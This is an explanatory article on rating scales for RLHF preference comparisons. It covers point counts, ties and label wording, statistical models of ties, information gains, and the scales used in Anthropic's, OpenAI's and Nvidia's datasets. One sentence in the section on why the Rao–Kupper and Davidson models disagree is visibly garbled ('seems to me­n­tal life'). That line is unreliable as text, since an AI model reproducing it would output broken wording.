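# Rating scales for human preference comparisons: number of points, ties, and their effect on the data and on reward models

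## What a preference scale records and how a reward model uses it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training language models on people's judgements of their output. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then ask people to compare its responses, and use the answers to fit a reward model, a second model that gives each response a score. Finally, they train the language model further so that its responses earn higher scores. In the second step, people record their judgements by choosing from a row of buttons, so the choice of buttons limits what they can express.

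### The comparison task

In the basic task, an annotator reads a prompt and two responses, A and B, and gives one answer. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that the AI company Anthropic ran. Paid workers chatted with a language model on any topic, saw two responses at each of the model's turns, picked the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from there. In a parallel task, workers tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful response.

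Developers compare responses partly because people can tell a good answer from a bad one more easily than they can write a good one, as Lambert notes. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study in which experts judged paintings, gives another reason to prefer comparisons: unlike marks out of five, they don't require people to hold an absolute scale in mind. The study's 15 annotators spent roughly 108 hours on pairs and 7 on single ratings because they judged far more pairs than paintings. The median time per judgment was similar, at 21 to 28 seconds for a pair and 12 to 46 seconds for a single painting.

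Comparisons are expensive enough that developers have a reason to collect more from each pair than which response won. A graded scale records both which response the annotator prefers (direction) and how much better they say it is (strength). But it also brings back some of the difficulty of absolute rating, because the annotator has to keep the meaning of "slightly better" consistent from one pair to the next.

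### Points, ties and wording

The designer of a preference scale makes three choices that are easy to confuse: how many points to include, whether to offer a tie, and how to word the points. The point count is the total number of ordered answers across both directions. A tie option lets the rater answer that neither response is better, and a scale without one is called a forced choice.

Whether a scale includes a tie often depends on whether it has an odd or even number of points, because only an odd scale has a middle position. Lambert gives the examples of a five-point scale with "tie" at its centre and an eight-point scale, from Anthropic's early work, with no centre. The length of a scale does not determine whether it includes a tie. The painting experts had three options, "A wins", "tie" and "B wins". *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) had people compare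 two screen designs on a four-point scale with no neutral option.

A form can have more buttons than its scale has points. For example, a form that offers A, B, tie and "both bad" has four buttons but only three ordered points, because "both bad" means that both responses are unacceptable and doesn't fall on the scale from A to B.

A dataset can contain middle values even if the annotation form had no middle option. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a public dataset, three to five annotators judged each pair and had to choose a side. The dataset's builders then took the three most similar answers, averaged them and rounded to the nearest whole number. Two mild votes for one response and one mild vote for the other (1, 1 and −1) average to a third, which rounds to zero and looks like a tie, even though all three annotators chose a side.

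The wording of the labels gets less attention, but for close calls it may matter as much as the other two choices. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chat assistants should use what they remember about a user, labelled its five points "A much better", "A slightly better", "about the same", and the matching two for B. Lambert's course slides, *Lecture 8*, show a five-point scale whose second point is "A better". An annotator with a faint preference can comfortably choose "slightly better" but may hesitate to choose "better". The wording of the midpoint matters too, because "about the same" allows for a small difference and "tie", read strictly, does not.

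### One judgement on four forms

In a simple model, the annotator senses which response is better and by how much, then chooses the button that best matches. A cut-off is the size of difference at which the annotator moves from one button to the next. Nobody can see these cut-offs, and they may differ between two people who agree about the responses or drift in one person over an afternoon.

Suppose an annotator reads two correct explanations of how to descale a kettle, A and B, and leans slightly towards A because it is a little clearer. The table shows how the annotator would probably answer on four forms, depending on whether they count a slight leaning as a preference. The last column shows what remains after binarisation, in which developers reduce each label to a "chosen" and a "rejected" response and discard the strength of the preference.

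| Form | Small leaning counts | Small leaning does not count | After binarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two buttons | A | A | A chosen, B rejected |
| A, B, tie, both bad | A | Tie | A chosen, B rejected; or no pair |
| Five points with a tie | 2, "A slightly better" | 3, "about the same" | A chosen, B rejected; or no pair |
| Eight points, no tie | 4, the mildest A | 4, the mildest A | A chosen, B rejected, unless the developer drops the mildest answers |

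The two-button form produces the same record as it would if A had been superb and B useless. The five-point and eight-point forms distinguish these cases, since an annotator who found A superb would have pressed 1, but binarisation removes the distinction. On the two forms with a tie, two people with the same slight preference for A can leave different records, because one may choose A and the other the tie. Only the choice of A reaches the reward model. If both explanations had been wrong, the annotator might have pressed "both bad" on the second form, which would also have left the slight preference for A unrecorded.

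How an eight-point rating affects the training data depends largely on how the developer processes it. Bai and colleagues kept a comparison only if the worker chose something stronger than the weakest preference, and they treated all the comparisons they kept as binary and equally weighted. Under that rule, the slight preference for A disappears from the training data, much as it would if the annotator had marked a tie and the developer had discarded ties.

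Lambert calls binarisation the most common way to handle graded labels and says that attempts to use preference strength have not produced a standard method. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, say that developers binarise for convenience, since binary pairs are easy to optimise, and that they do so without regard to how hard the prompt was or how good the two responses were on average.

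### The Bradley–Terry model and the standard loss

The reason binary pairs are convenient lies in the formula behind most reward models. The Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952, gives each item a positive strength *p* and sets the probability that a judge prefers item *i* to item *j* at *p_i* / (*p_i* + *p_j*). Writing each *p* as the exponential of a score *r* turns this into

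$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The probability depends only on the reward difference, which is the score of one response minus the score of the other. As Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score does not change the probability.

To fit a reward model, developers look for scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For one pair, with *r_c* as the score of the chosen response and *r_r* as the score of the rejected one, that means minimising

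$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_c - r_r) = \log\left(1 + e^{-(r_c - r_r)}\right)$$

If a reward model currently gives the clearer kettle explanation (A) a score of 1.5 and the other (B) 0.5, the difference is 1, and the model predicts that a person prefers A with probability σ(1), or 0.73. If the label records a preference for A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If it records a preference for B, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31, and training changes the scores much more, raising B's relative to A's.

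The loss depends only on the two scores and which response won. In this example, an annotator who pressed 1 on the eight-point scale and one who pressed 4 both produce a loss of 0.31 and the same adjustment to the model. The size of that adjustment depends on how wrong the model already is, because the slope of the loss is one minus the predicted probability, here 0.27. The loss for a single pair keeps falling towards zero as the winner's score rises further above the loser's, even when the annotator thought the two responses nearly equal. At a reward difference of 3, it is 0.05.

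Disagreement among raters limits how far apart the loss pushes two scores. If 100 people judge the kettle pair and 73 choose A, the average loss is lowest where σ of the reward difference equals 0.73, which is at a difference of about 1. Many binary labels together therefore carry graded information, but it is the share of people who would choose A, which may not match how much better they think A is. If two responses are identical except for a typing error in one, nearly everyone will choose the clean copy but hardly anyone will call it much better, and the loss still pushes the scores far apart. When people split evenly on a pair, its scores end up close together, even if both sides feel strongly.

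Bai and colleagues checked how well reward differences match these shares. The predicted probabilities were very close to the observed frequencies for a reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons, and slightly too close to 50% for one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness. This is good evidence that binary labels are enough to learn how often people will prefer a response, but only when preferences are clear, because the weakest preferences had already been removed from the data.

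A tie fits the standard loss even less well than strength does. The formula needs a chosen and a rejected response, and a tie supplies neither, so the developer has to drop the pair or change the loss. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) uses a loss that accepts "no preference" as a target of one half for each response. "Both bad" is harder still, because it is a judgement about how good the two responses are, and the formula cannot represent that when it contains only the difference between their scores.

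### Noise and cut-offs

The Bradley–Terry formula can also be read as a model of how an annotator chooses a button. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives it as a special case of a broader model in which quality is uncertain, with random variation that follows a logistic distribution of scale one. In this reading, the difference the annotator feels on a given occasion is the reward difference plus noise. A two-button form has a single cut-off at zero, and the felt difference falls on A's side of it with probability σ(*r_A* − *r_B*).

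A scale has one fewer cut-off than it has points, so a five-point scale has four and an eight-point scale has seven. Statisticians can estimate the cut-offs from the answers. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trains reward models on labels that run from −3 to +3 and learns the six cut-offs together with the scores. One version requires the cut-offs for one response to mirror those for the other, while another lets all six vary independently.

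This noise also suggests that a single judgement of a close pair may carry little information. If the true reward difference is 0.3, an annotator on a two-button form chooses A about 57% of the time, and two independent answers from that annotator agree only 51% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Real repeat judgements show some of this inconsistency. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers, and preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The "slightly better" answers were inconsistent enough that the researchers tested models only on pairs marked "much better". With 75 comparisons from ten people, the 68.0% figure could easily be ten points off in either direction. The participants were also judging personalised answers, and taste may shift more than judgements of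 fact.

### What kinds of evidence there are

Lambert writes in the slides that the number of points and the presence of ties are "both design choices that change the data you collect". That is surely right, but the effect has not been measured much. In the book, Lambert calls the interface "more of an art than a science" and says the effect of subtle changes to it is not well studied. In 2023, Lambert and colleagues asked how to measure the impact of a user interface on preference data, and left the question open.

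The existing evidence comes from several kinds of work, each with its own weakness. Statistical theory can predict what an extra point or a tie button should add, if annotators use their cut-offs as the theory assumes. Records of deployed annotation show which buttons people pressed, but two projects with different scales usually also differ in their annotators, prompts and models. Training experiments such as *Beyond Binary Preferences* measure the effect on reward models by varying the loss on existing labels, so they don't show how the same people would have answered on a different form.

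Controlled experiments with people address the question most directly, but few of them use pairs of chat responses. *Baby Bear* (2024) compared sliders with ordinal scales and found that the single slider and the single ordinal scale gave the most consistent rankings, but its annotators rated reviews one at a time. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten experts gave feedback for 21 minutes on each of two interfaces, one for comparing pairs and one for comparing groups. The group interface led to better results in seven of the ten sessions. The researchers claim no statistical significance, and if the two interfaces were equally good, the group interface would still win at least seven of ten sessions about one time in six.

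Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give the clearest sign that the form itself can change preferences. Their subjects compared stretches of a simple driving game, in which a vehicle loses a point for each move and gains points for coins and for reaching a goal. In one experiment the researchers changed only the question, and in some settings, but not all, the answers moved significantly towards the rule that the new question suggested. Comparing stretches of a driving game with known scores is very different from comparing two explanations of how to descale a kettle, but the result counts against an assumption that the researchers find throughout RLHF for language models, that the interface either makes no difference or is already good enough to reveal a stable preference.

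## What statistical models predict about more points and ties

Statisticians built models of graded comparisons and ties decades before reward models existed, mostly to analyse taste tests, market research and sport. These models quantify an annotator's noise and cut-offs. Given a reward difference, they predict how often annotators will choose each option, how far a developer who discards ties will misjudge the difference, and how much an extra point on the scale helps.

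### The ordered logit model

Write *d* for the reward difference, *r_A* − *r_B*. In the ordered logit model, the felt difference is still *d* plus logistic noise, but the scale can have any number of buttons. Number the buttons from 1, the strongest preference for A, to *K*, the strongest preference for B, and call the cut-offs between them *c_1* > *c_2* > … > *c_{K−1}*. The annotator presses button *k* or a lower-numbered one when the felt difference exceeds *c_k*, which happens with probability

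$$Q_k = \sigma(d - c_k)$$

The share of answers on button *k* alone is *q_k* = *Q_k* − *Q_{k−1}*, where *Q_0* = 0 and *Q_K* = 1. With two buttons and one cut-off at zero, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

Suppose A's reward is 0.5 higher than B's and the annotators use a five-point scale with cut-offs at 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. The model predicts that 27% of answers will be "A much better", 23% "A slightly better", 23% "about the same", 15% "B slightly better" and 12% "B much better". The answers spread over the whole scale because the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.8, more than three times the reward difference.

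Agresti (1992) points out in *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data* that, under this model, the odds of rating A better by at least some amount are *e*^{2*d*} times the odds of rating B better by at least that much, whatever the amount. Here that factor is 2.7, both for "much better" and for "at least slightly better". If the factor in real data differed a lot between cut-offs, the model would be wrong.

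Agresti fitted the model to a 1958 experiment in which 30 secretaries compared five brands of typewriter ribbon, two at a time, on a seven-point scale with "no preference" in the middle. The model fitted well, with cut-offs at about ±0.37, ±0.83 and ±2.40, so mild preference covered a range only 0.46 wide and moderate preference a range of 1.57. The raw counts show the same pattern, with 135 of the 300 judgements moderate and only 52 mild. Coding mild, moderate and strong as 1, 2 and 3 assumes equal steps, which these secretaries didn't use. A reward model can instead learn the cut-offs from the labels, as in *Beyond Binary Preferences*.

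Merging neighbouring buttons removes a cut-off but does not change *d*. Iannario, Monti and Scalera (2021), in *The number of response categories in ordered response models*, use this property to compare scales of different lengths. If the model holds, three-point and eight-point forms measure the same reward difference, and the longer form only measures it more precisely.

### Rao and Kupper's model of ties

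Merging the two A buttons and the two B buttons in the five-point example leaves three answers, A, tie and B, with cut-offs at 0.5 and −0.5. This is the model of ties that Rao and Kupper published in 1967. An annotator calls a tie when the felt difference lies between −*c* and *c*:

$$P(A) = \sigma(d - c), \qquad P(B) = \sigma(-d - c), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 1 - P(A) - P(B)$$

Rao and Kupper wrote it differently, using the positive strengths *p_A* and *p_B* of the Bradley–Terry model and a parameter θ of at least 1:

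$$P(A) = \frac{p_A}{p_A + \theta\, p_B}$$

Dividing the numerator and denominator by *p_A* and setting θ = *e^c* and *p_A*/*p_B* = *e^d* turns this into 1/(1 + *e*^{*c*−*d*}), which is σ(*d* − *c*). So the Rao–Kupper model is the ordered logit with three categories, as Agresti notes. *Bradley-Terry-Luce models with an ordered response* (1986) derives the same kind of graded model from assumptions about random utility, with models of ties as special cases.

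With *d* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.5, annotators choose A 50.0% of the time, B 26.9% and a tie 23.1%. If a developer drops the ties and fits the standard loss, the estimated reward difference is the logarithm of 50.0/26.9, or 0.62, which is about a quarter larger than the true difference of 0.5. Another common method counts each tie as half a win for each side. That gives A 61.6% and B 38.4%, and an estimated difference of 0.47. An earlier analysis of votes on the public site Chatbot Arena used this method, and Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) set out to improve that analysis in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*.

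The size of the error depends on how readily annotators call a tie. If they tie on a share *t* of equally good pairs (24.5% with these cut-offs), dropping the ties multiplies small apparent differences by 1 + *t*, and counting them as half-wins multiplies those differences by 1 − *t*². If *t* were 50%, dropping ties would enlarge small differences by 50%, and counting them as half-wins would shrink them by 25%.

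Dropping ties stretches small score differences by a larger factor than large ones. With cut-offs at ±0.5, a difference of 0.5 becomes 0.62, an increase of 24%, while a difference of 3 becomes 3.45, an increase of 15%. A reward model trained on the remaining pairs would therefore exaggerate small differences by the largest percentage. Stretching every difference by the same factor would do little damage, because the scores would keep their relative sizes.

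### Davidson's model

Davidson proposed a different model in 1970. The three answers have probabilities in the proportions

$$P(A) : P(\text{tie}) : P(B) = p_A : \nu\sqrt{p_A p_B} : p_B$$

where the parameter ν (nu) sets how common ties are. The ratio of A answers to B answers is always *p_A*/*p_B*, or *e^d*, no matter how large ν is. This follows a principle from the theory of choice, Luce's axiom, under which adding an option to a menu doesn't change the relative odds of the options already on it.

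If Davidson's model is right, dropping ties does not bias the estimate. For example, if A's true score is 0.5 higher than B's and 23.1% of comparisons are ties, A wins 47.9% of comparisons and B wins 29.0%. The natural logarithm of the ratio of those wins is 0.50, which matches the true difference. Counting ties as half-wins biases the estimate more under Davidson's model than under the Rao–Kupper model.

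| What the developer does with ties | Apparent difference if Rao–Kupper holds | Apparent difference if Davidson holds |
|---|---|---|
| Drops them | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Counts each as half a win | 0.47 | 0.38 |

The true difference is 0.50 and 23.1% of comparisons are ties in every case. None of these errors changes which response ranks higher, so a developer who only wants to rank two responses can ignore them. But the treatment of ties matters for a reward model, because the model also learns the size of the difference.

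Statisticians have long distinguished these two purposes. In the review *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley (1982), for whom the Bradley–Terry model is partly named, cites a 1952 proof that omitting ties gives the most powerful test of whether two items differ at all. He adds that a company estimating its share of a consumer market surely needs to treat ties differently. Training a reward model is closer to estimating market share.

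### Why the two models disagree

The Rao–Kupper and Davidson models differ in which answers a tie button replaces. If response A's reward is 0.5 higher than B's, annotators without a tie button choose A 62.2% of the time and B 37.8%. Under Rao–Kupper, the tie button replaces close calls, which make up a larger share of B's answers because annotators who felt that the worse response was better usually felt it only faintly. A loses 20% of its answers and B loses 29%, so the remaining answers favour A more heavily. Under Davidson, each loses 23%, so the balance between them stays the same.

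Rao–Kupper seems to me­n­tal life the more natural account of someone who reads two responses and can't separate them.

Davidson's model would fit better if many ties came from haste or indifference, because such ties would replace A answers and B answers at similar rates.

Answers about a single pair can't show whether Rao–Kupper or Davidson is the right model. Each model has two adjustable parameters, and three shares that add up to 100% contain only two independent numbers. For example, both models fit shares of 50.0%, 23.1% and 26.9% perfectly, Rao–Kupper with a reward difference of 0.5 and Davidson with a difference of 0.62.

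Pairs of varying closeness are more useful for telling the models apart, because the models differ in how quickly they predict ties become rarer as one response pulls ahead. Under Rao–Kupper, the share of ties is a constant (θ² − 1) times the product of the A and B shares. Under Davidson's model, it is a constant (ν) times the square root of that product, as given in *Paired comparisons with ties*. In the table, both models are set to produce 24.5% ties on evenly matched pairs.

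| A's share of the answers that name a winner | Ties under Rao–Kupper | Ties under Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24.5% | 24.5% |
| 75% | 20.4% | 21.9% |
| 90% | 12.0% | 16.3% |
| 95% | 7.1% | 12.4% |
| 99% | 1.6% | 6.1% |

Lopsided pairs distinguish the models best. If the tie rate on even pairs is already known, about 120 answers on pairs where A wins 95% of the non-tied answers would put the two predictions two standard errors apart. On pairs where A wins 75%, it would take about 2,900. The answers must concern the same two responses, or pairs with similar reward differences. If A is far better on half the prompts and B is far better on the rest, the pooled answers look as if A and B were evenly matched but had unusually few ties.

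An experiment could also test the models by giving the same pairs to two randomly assigned groups of annotators, only one of which has a tie button. For a reward difference of 0.5, the Rao–Kupper model predicts that the button raises A's share of decided answers from 62.2% to 65.0%, while the Davidson model predicts no change. Detecting a gap that small would take about 2,400 decided answers from each group, though wider cut-offs would make the gap larger and easier to detect.

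Older datasets were mostly too small to tell the two models apart. Bradley says that they give "very similar results in applications" and that choosing between them is a matter of intuitive appeal. Agresti's ribbon data show a similar problem. He fitted both the ordered logit and the adjacent-categories model, which describes the odds between each button and its neighbour and reduces to Davidson's model when there are three buttons. In the adjacent-categories model, if the odds of mildly preferring one ribbon to another are 3.4, the odds of moderately preferring it are 3.4 squared, or about 11.5, and the odds of strongly preferring it are 3.4 cubed, or about 39. For the most lopsided pair, this model predicted 2.7 "no preference" answers out of 30 and the ordered logit predicted 2.5, while the secretaries gave 3.

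### How much information an extra point adds

Fisher information, *I*, measures how much each answer helps to estimate *d*. After *n* independent answers, the estimate has a standard error of about 1/√(*nI*), so doubling *I* reduces the standard error as much as doubling *n*. To calculate *I*, statisticians find how fast the logarithm of each button's probability changes as *d* changes, square that rate, and average the squares, weighting each button by how often annotators press it.

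The slope of σ(*z*) is σ(*z*)(1 − σ(*z*)). The slope of *q_k* is therefore *Q_k*(1 − *Q_k*) − *Q_{k−1}*(1 − *Q_{k−1}*), which factorises into *q_k*(1 − *Q_{k−1}* − *Q_k*). Dividing by *q_k* gives the slope of the logarithm, and so

$$I = \sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k\,(1 - Q_{k-1} - Q_k)^2 = \frac{1}{3}\left(1 - \sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k^3\right)$$

The second step works because three times each term in the first sum, plus *q_k*³, equals half of (1 − 2*Q_{k−1}*)³ − (1 − 2*Q_k*)³, and these halved differences add up to 1 over the whole scale. The formula treats the cut-offs as known, which is reasonable when a developer estimates them from thousands of other pairs.

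With a very large number of narrow buttons, the sum of cubes shrinks to nothing and *I* approaches 1/3. That is the most an answer could reveal, equivalent to reading the felt difference exactly. If the two responses are equally good and annotators use all *K* buttons equally often, every *q_k* is 1/*K* and

$$I = \frac{1}{3}\left(1 - \frac{1}{K^2}\right)$$

Two points give 75% of the maximum, three give 89%, five give 96% and eight give 98%. This makes 100 answers on a five-point scale equivalent to 128 on a two-button form, and 100 on an eight-point scale equivalent to 131. With a perfect slider, 100 answers would be equivalent to 133. Going from five points to eight adds about 2.5%, so the choice between them matters little for close pairs.

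Annotators rarely use all the buttons equally, but moderately uneven use makes little difference. With the secretaries' cut-offs, the seven-point scale would give 97% of the maximum for two equally good ribbons, compared with 98% if the secretaries had used the buttons evenly.

The gain is much larger when one response is clearly better. The next table increases the reward difference while keeping the cut-offs that would divide answers equally if the two responses were equally good.

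| Points | *d* = 0 | *d* = 1 | *d* = 2 | *d* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 59% | 31% | 14% |
| 3 | 89% | 79% | 51% | 25% |
| 5 | 96% | 91% | 72% | 42% |
| 8 | 98% | 96% | 86% | 59% |

At a difference of 2, annotators with two buttons choose A 88% of the time, so one more vote for A does little to show whether the true difference is 2 or 3. An answer on the five-point scale gives as much information there as 2.3 two-button answers, and one on the eight-point scale gives as much as 2.7. A few two-button answers would already show which response is better, so the extra information helps the developer estimate how large the gap is, and binarising the answers discards it.

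Iannario and colleagues found the same pattern for scales on which people rate one thing at a time. They calculated how precisely a regression could estimate a predictor's effect from ratings with different numbers of categories. In their simplest case with logistic noise and equally likely categories, the variance of the estimate was 7.28 with three categories, 5.74 with five, 5.16 with eight and 4.77 with twenty. Five categories gave 83% of the precision of twenty, rather than 96%, because the cases being rated differed widely. In a case with stronger effects, five gave 64%. They conclude that adding categories usually improves precision considerably up to seven categories and marginally beyond ten.

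They also warn against reducing a graded answer to two categories afterwards. In the simplest logistic case, with evenly spaced cut-offs, reducing eight categories to two multiplied the variance by 2.1, so a researcher would need about twice as many answers for the same precision. In simulations with stronger effects, 200 answers on an eleven-point scale gave about the same accuracy as 400 on a three-point scale.

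A tie button also adds a point to the scale, but its value depends on which model of ties is right. For two equally good responses and a tie share of *t*, the information per answer is (1 − *t*)(1 + *t*)²/4 under Rao–Kupper and (1 − *t*)/4 under Davidson, compared with 1/4 on a form without ties. At a tie share of 24.5%, the button therefore raises the information by 17% under Rao–Kupper and lowers it by 24.5% under Davidson. Under Rao–Kupper, the button removes the least reliable answers, which increases the information as long as ties stay below 62%, with the largest gain when a third of answers are ties. Under Davidson, the lost answers are as reliable as the rest, so forced choice is always more informative on evenly matched pairs.

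### Where the assumptions can fail

These calculations assume that an annotator's cut-offs stay fixed, that all annotators share them, and that the noise doesn't depend on the rating form. Probably none of these assumptions is exactly true, and each affects the data differently when it fails.

Suppose a tired annotator starts calling ties more readily, so that the cut-offs move from ±0.5 to ±1. For the same reward difference of 0.5, the share of ties rises from 23% to 44%. If the shift happens halfway through a batch and is unrelated to the content, it barely affects the estimate. A Rao–Kupper model with a single pair of cut-offs, fitted to the pooled answers, puts the difference at 0.49. The error is larger if the hardest prompts come last, because the extra ties then fall on those prompts and the model underestimates the differences in quality between their responses.

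Cut-offs can also move with the order in which responses appear. Agresti represents a preference for the response shown first as a shift of all the cut-offs in one direction. In any single answer, this shift is indistinguishable from a change in the reward difference. Developers usually show each response first half the time, but Bradley observes that his models of order effects don't support this balancing as an exact correction. If A's reward is 2 higher than B's and being shown first adds 1 to a response's advantage, annotators with two buttons choose A 95% of the time when it comes first and 73% when it comes second. The average is 84%, which corresponds to a difference of 1.67 instead of 2.

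Differences between annotators may matter more, especially when developers drop ties. If two people judge many pairs with a reward difference of 0.5, one with cut-offs at ±0.1 and the other at ±1.5, the first calls 5% of pairs ties and the second 61%. After the developer drops the ties, 71% of the remaining answers come from the first annotator, so the reward model learns mostly that person's preferences. On a graded scale, one person's "slightly better" may be another's "much better", so the recorded strength depends partly on who answered. The tendency to call ties can also vary with the items being compared. Ameli and colleagues found that models with one tie parameter for all pairs of chatbots had errors above 10% on ties.

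Repeated answers from one person also provide less independent evidence than the same number of answers from different people. Agresti had 53 students each make three comparisons among Coke, Classic Coke and Pepsi on a five-point scale. When he treated all the answers as independent, the test for any difference between the drinks gave a statistic of 7.79 (p ≈ 0.02). When he allowed for correlation between each student's answers, the statistic fell to 3.41 (p ≈ 0.18). He cautions against generalising from so small a sample, but treating labels as independent could also overstate the evidence in a preference dataset where a few annotators supply thousands of labels.

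The case for more points depends most on the assumption that adding them doesn't change the noise in annotators' answers. More buttons might make annotators read more carefully, or might tire and confuse them. Information is inversely proportional to the square of the noise, so on close pairs a 13% increase in noise would cancel the entire advantage of five points over two, and an increase of just over 1% would cancel the advantage of eight over five. If a five-point answer to such a pair takes 28% longer than a two-button answer, it yields no more information per hour. If the noise rose equally for everyone, all the reward differences would shrink by the same factor and the ranking of responses would stay the same. If a developer pooled answers from two forms with different noise, equal gaps in quality would produce unequal gaps in score.

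## Graded scales used with paid annotators, from Anthropic's eight points onward

How much these predictions matter depends on how often paid annotators press each button and how often two annotators agree on the same pair. Public evidence comes from a handful of datasets. Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the textbook, that as of 2026 no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. The chapter names Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets as the largest recent releases of human preference data. Anthropic and OpenAI described their rating forms in earlier papers, and the research institute Ai2 built MultiPref, a dataset with a tie option.

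### Anthropic's eight buttons

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes an early version of Anthropic's interface, which showed two responses and let the user choose one. A few months later, Bai and colleagues used a version that also let workers show how strong their preference was. Lambert describes this version as having eight points, four for each response. The instructions call the two middle buttons "the small A or small B", so larger letters seem to have marked stronger preferences. Workers had to decide for themselves how much better a response must be for them to choose a larger letter.

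The forced choice had a practical use, because the conversation continued from the response the worker chose. With a tie button, the software would have had to pick a response itself. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons, so a worker who pressed the small A to mark a weak preference on the first turn affected the next three comparisons, even if the researchers later discarded the first.

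The detailed instructions for the helpfulness task told workers to press one of the middle buttons if the two responses were equally helpful or equally unhelpful, and especially if both had serious problems. The stated purpose was to avoid teaching the model bad behaviour. The instructions were behind a link, so some workers may never have read them, although the researchers also discussed difficult cases with their regular workers on Slack.

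The form had no tie button, but its two middle buttons served the same purpose. The researchers dropped the weakest preferences, including these answers, and wrote, "so in particular we do not include ties".

Those two buttons also served as a "both bad" button. Suppose two explanations of how to descale a kettle both recommend bleach, and A is slightly easier to follow. A worker who followed the instructions would press the small A or the small B, just as they would for two excellent explanations they couldn't choose between. A worker with a slight preference between two good explanations might press the same button. Nobody could tell these cases apart from the button alone.

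A reward model may not need protection from pairs of bad responses. Lambert points out that a chosen response only has to be better than the alternative, and that models can still learn from well-labelled pairs in which both responses are wrong. The standard loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so marking the clearer bleach recipe as "chosen" does not in itself train the reward model to rate the recipe as good. It may still train the model to score dangerous advice higher when it is clearer, which is closer to what Anthropic's instructions seem meant to prevent.

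Dropping the weakest answers should affect the scores in the same way as dropping ties under the Rao–Kupper model. If workers used all eight buttons equally often when two responses were equally good, a quarter of those answers would fall on the middle two buttons, and a reward model trained on the rest would exaggerate small reward differences by about 25%.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* describes the public release of Anthropic's data, known as HH-RLHF, as containing over 160,000 pairs and a record of which response the worker preferred. That count matches the roughly 162,000 comparisons that Bai and colleagues report in their training data. The release leaves out how strongly workers preferred each response, so outsiders can't tell how often workers chose each point on the scale, whether the stronger answers were more reliable, or whether a different threshold would have produced a better reward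 model.

When the researchers first reviewed their workforce, about 20 workers had supplied some 80% of the data, so the habits of a few people largely determined which comparisons were kept. A worker who often pressed the small letters would have contributed fewer usable comparisons per conversation than one who preferred the big letters, even if the two held identical opinions. In the later stages, workers hired through the freelancing site Upwork could also rewrite one of the responses. The researchers recorded the rewritten version as better than the original, in place of the worker's comparison, so the direction of these preferences was assumed and their strength was not recorded. These labels made up less than 10% of the data from that period.

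### Agreement in Anthropic's and OpenAI's data

Bai and colleagues found that workers and Anthropic's researchers chose the same response about 63% of the time, which they call poor agreement. They contrast this with earlier work at OpenAI by Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020). *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that workers comparing short summaries of Reddit posts agreed with researchers on 77% of a sample of comparisons. If all pairs were equally difficult and each person chose independently, 63% agreement would imply that about 76% of people favour the same response in each pair, and 77% agreement would imply about 87%.

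The scale is a poor explanation for this gap. Anthropic's figure counts only which response workers preferred, not how strongly, and the researchers had removed the weakest preferences beforehand, so those preferences did not lower it. The figure rests on about 320 comparisons from the test set, so it could easily be five percentage points too high or too low. The researchers also suspect that the sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model, too, did several percentage points worse on it than on the full test set.

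The two companies also managed their workers differently. Anthropic picked people for the quality of their writing in conversations, never for agreement, and let them use their own intuitions about what was helpful. Stiennon and colleagues trained workers to match the researchers' judgements, answered questions in a shared chat room and gave regular feedback, because an earlier OpenAI project had produced summaries that workers rated highly but researchers did not. Their workers judged how faithfully each summary, shorter than 48 tokens (a few dozen words), conveyed the post. In Anthropic's open-ended conversations, workers who chose harder topics tended to get lower agreement scores, which is one reason the researchers stopped using agreement to assess them.

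OpenAI's workers used a nine-point scale to report how confident they were that one summary was better. Confidence differs from strength of preference, since someone can be certain that a summary is better and still think it only slightly better. The reward model learned only from which summary the worker preferred, so we can't learn much about the nine-point scale from either the 77% or the quality of the resulting model.

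OpenAI's researchers, who had defined the task, agreed with one another 73% of the time, with a standard error of four points, which is statistically indistinguishable from the workers' 77%. So a better form probably could not have raised agreement much for this kind of comparison without changing the question or removing the pairs that were hard to decide.

### HelpSteer's six answers

Nvidia's *HelpSteer2-Preference* replaced letters of different sizes with sentences. The annotator called one response "much better", "better" or "slightly better" than the other, and the dataset stores each answer as a number:

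| Wording | Number if Response 1 wins | Number if Response 2 wins |
|---|---|---|
| "Much better" | −3 | 3 |
| "Better" | −2 | 2 |
| "Slightly better" | −1 | 1 |

The scale has six points and no tie. Annotators could also answer "Neither response is valid", which the dataset stores as −100. The scale's designers followed the example of Anthropic and of Llama 2, a language model from Meta. They wanted to stop annotators from avoiding a choice and make them look harder at small differences.

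The guidelines also defined each strength of preference by the kind of difference between the responses. Annotators were to choose "much better" when only one response was correct or only one followed the instructions. "Better" was for two correct responses, one of which was clearer or better formatted. "Slightly better" was for minor differences or matters of taste between responses that were equally correct and followed the instructions equally well. Definitions like these should make annotators' cut-offs more consistent than letter sizes would, although annotators must still judge whether a response is "clearer" or only "slightly clearer".

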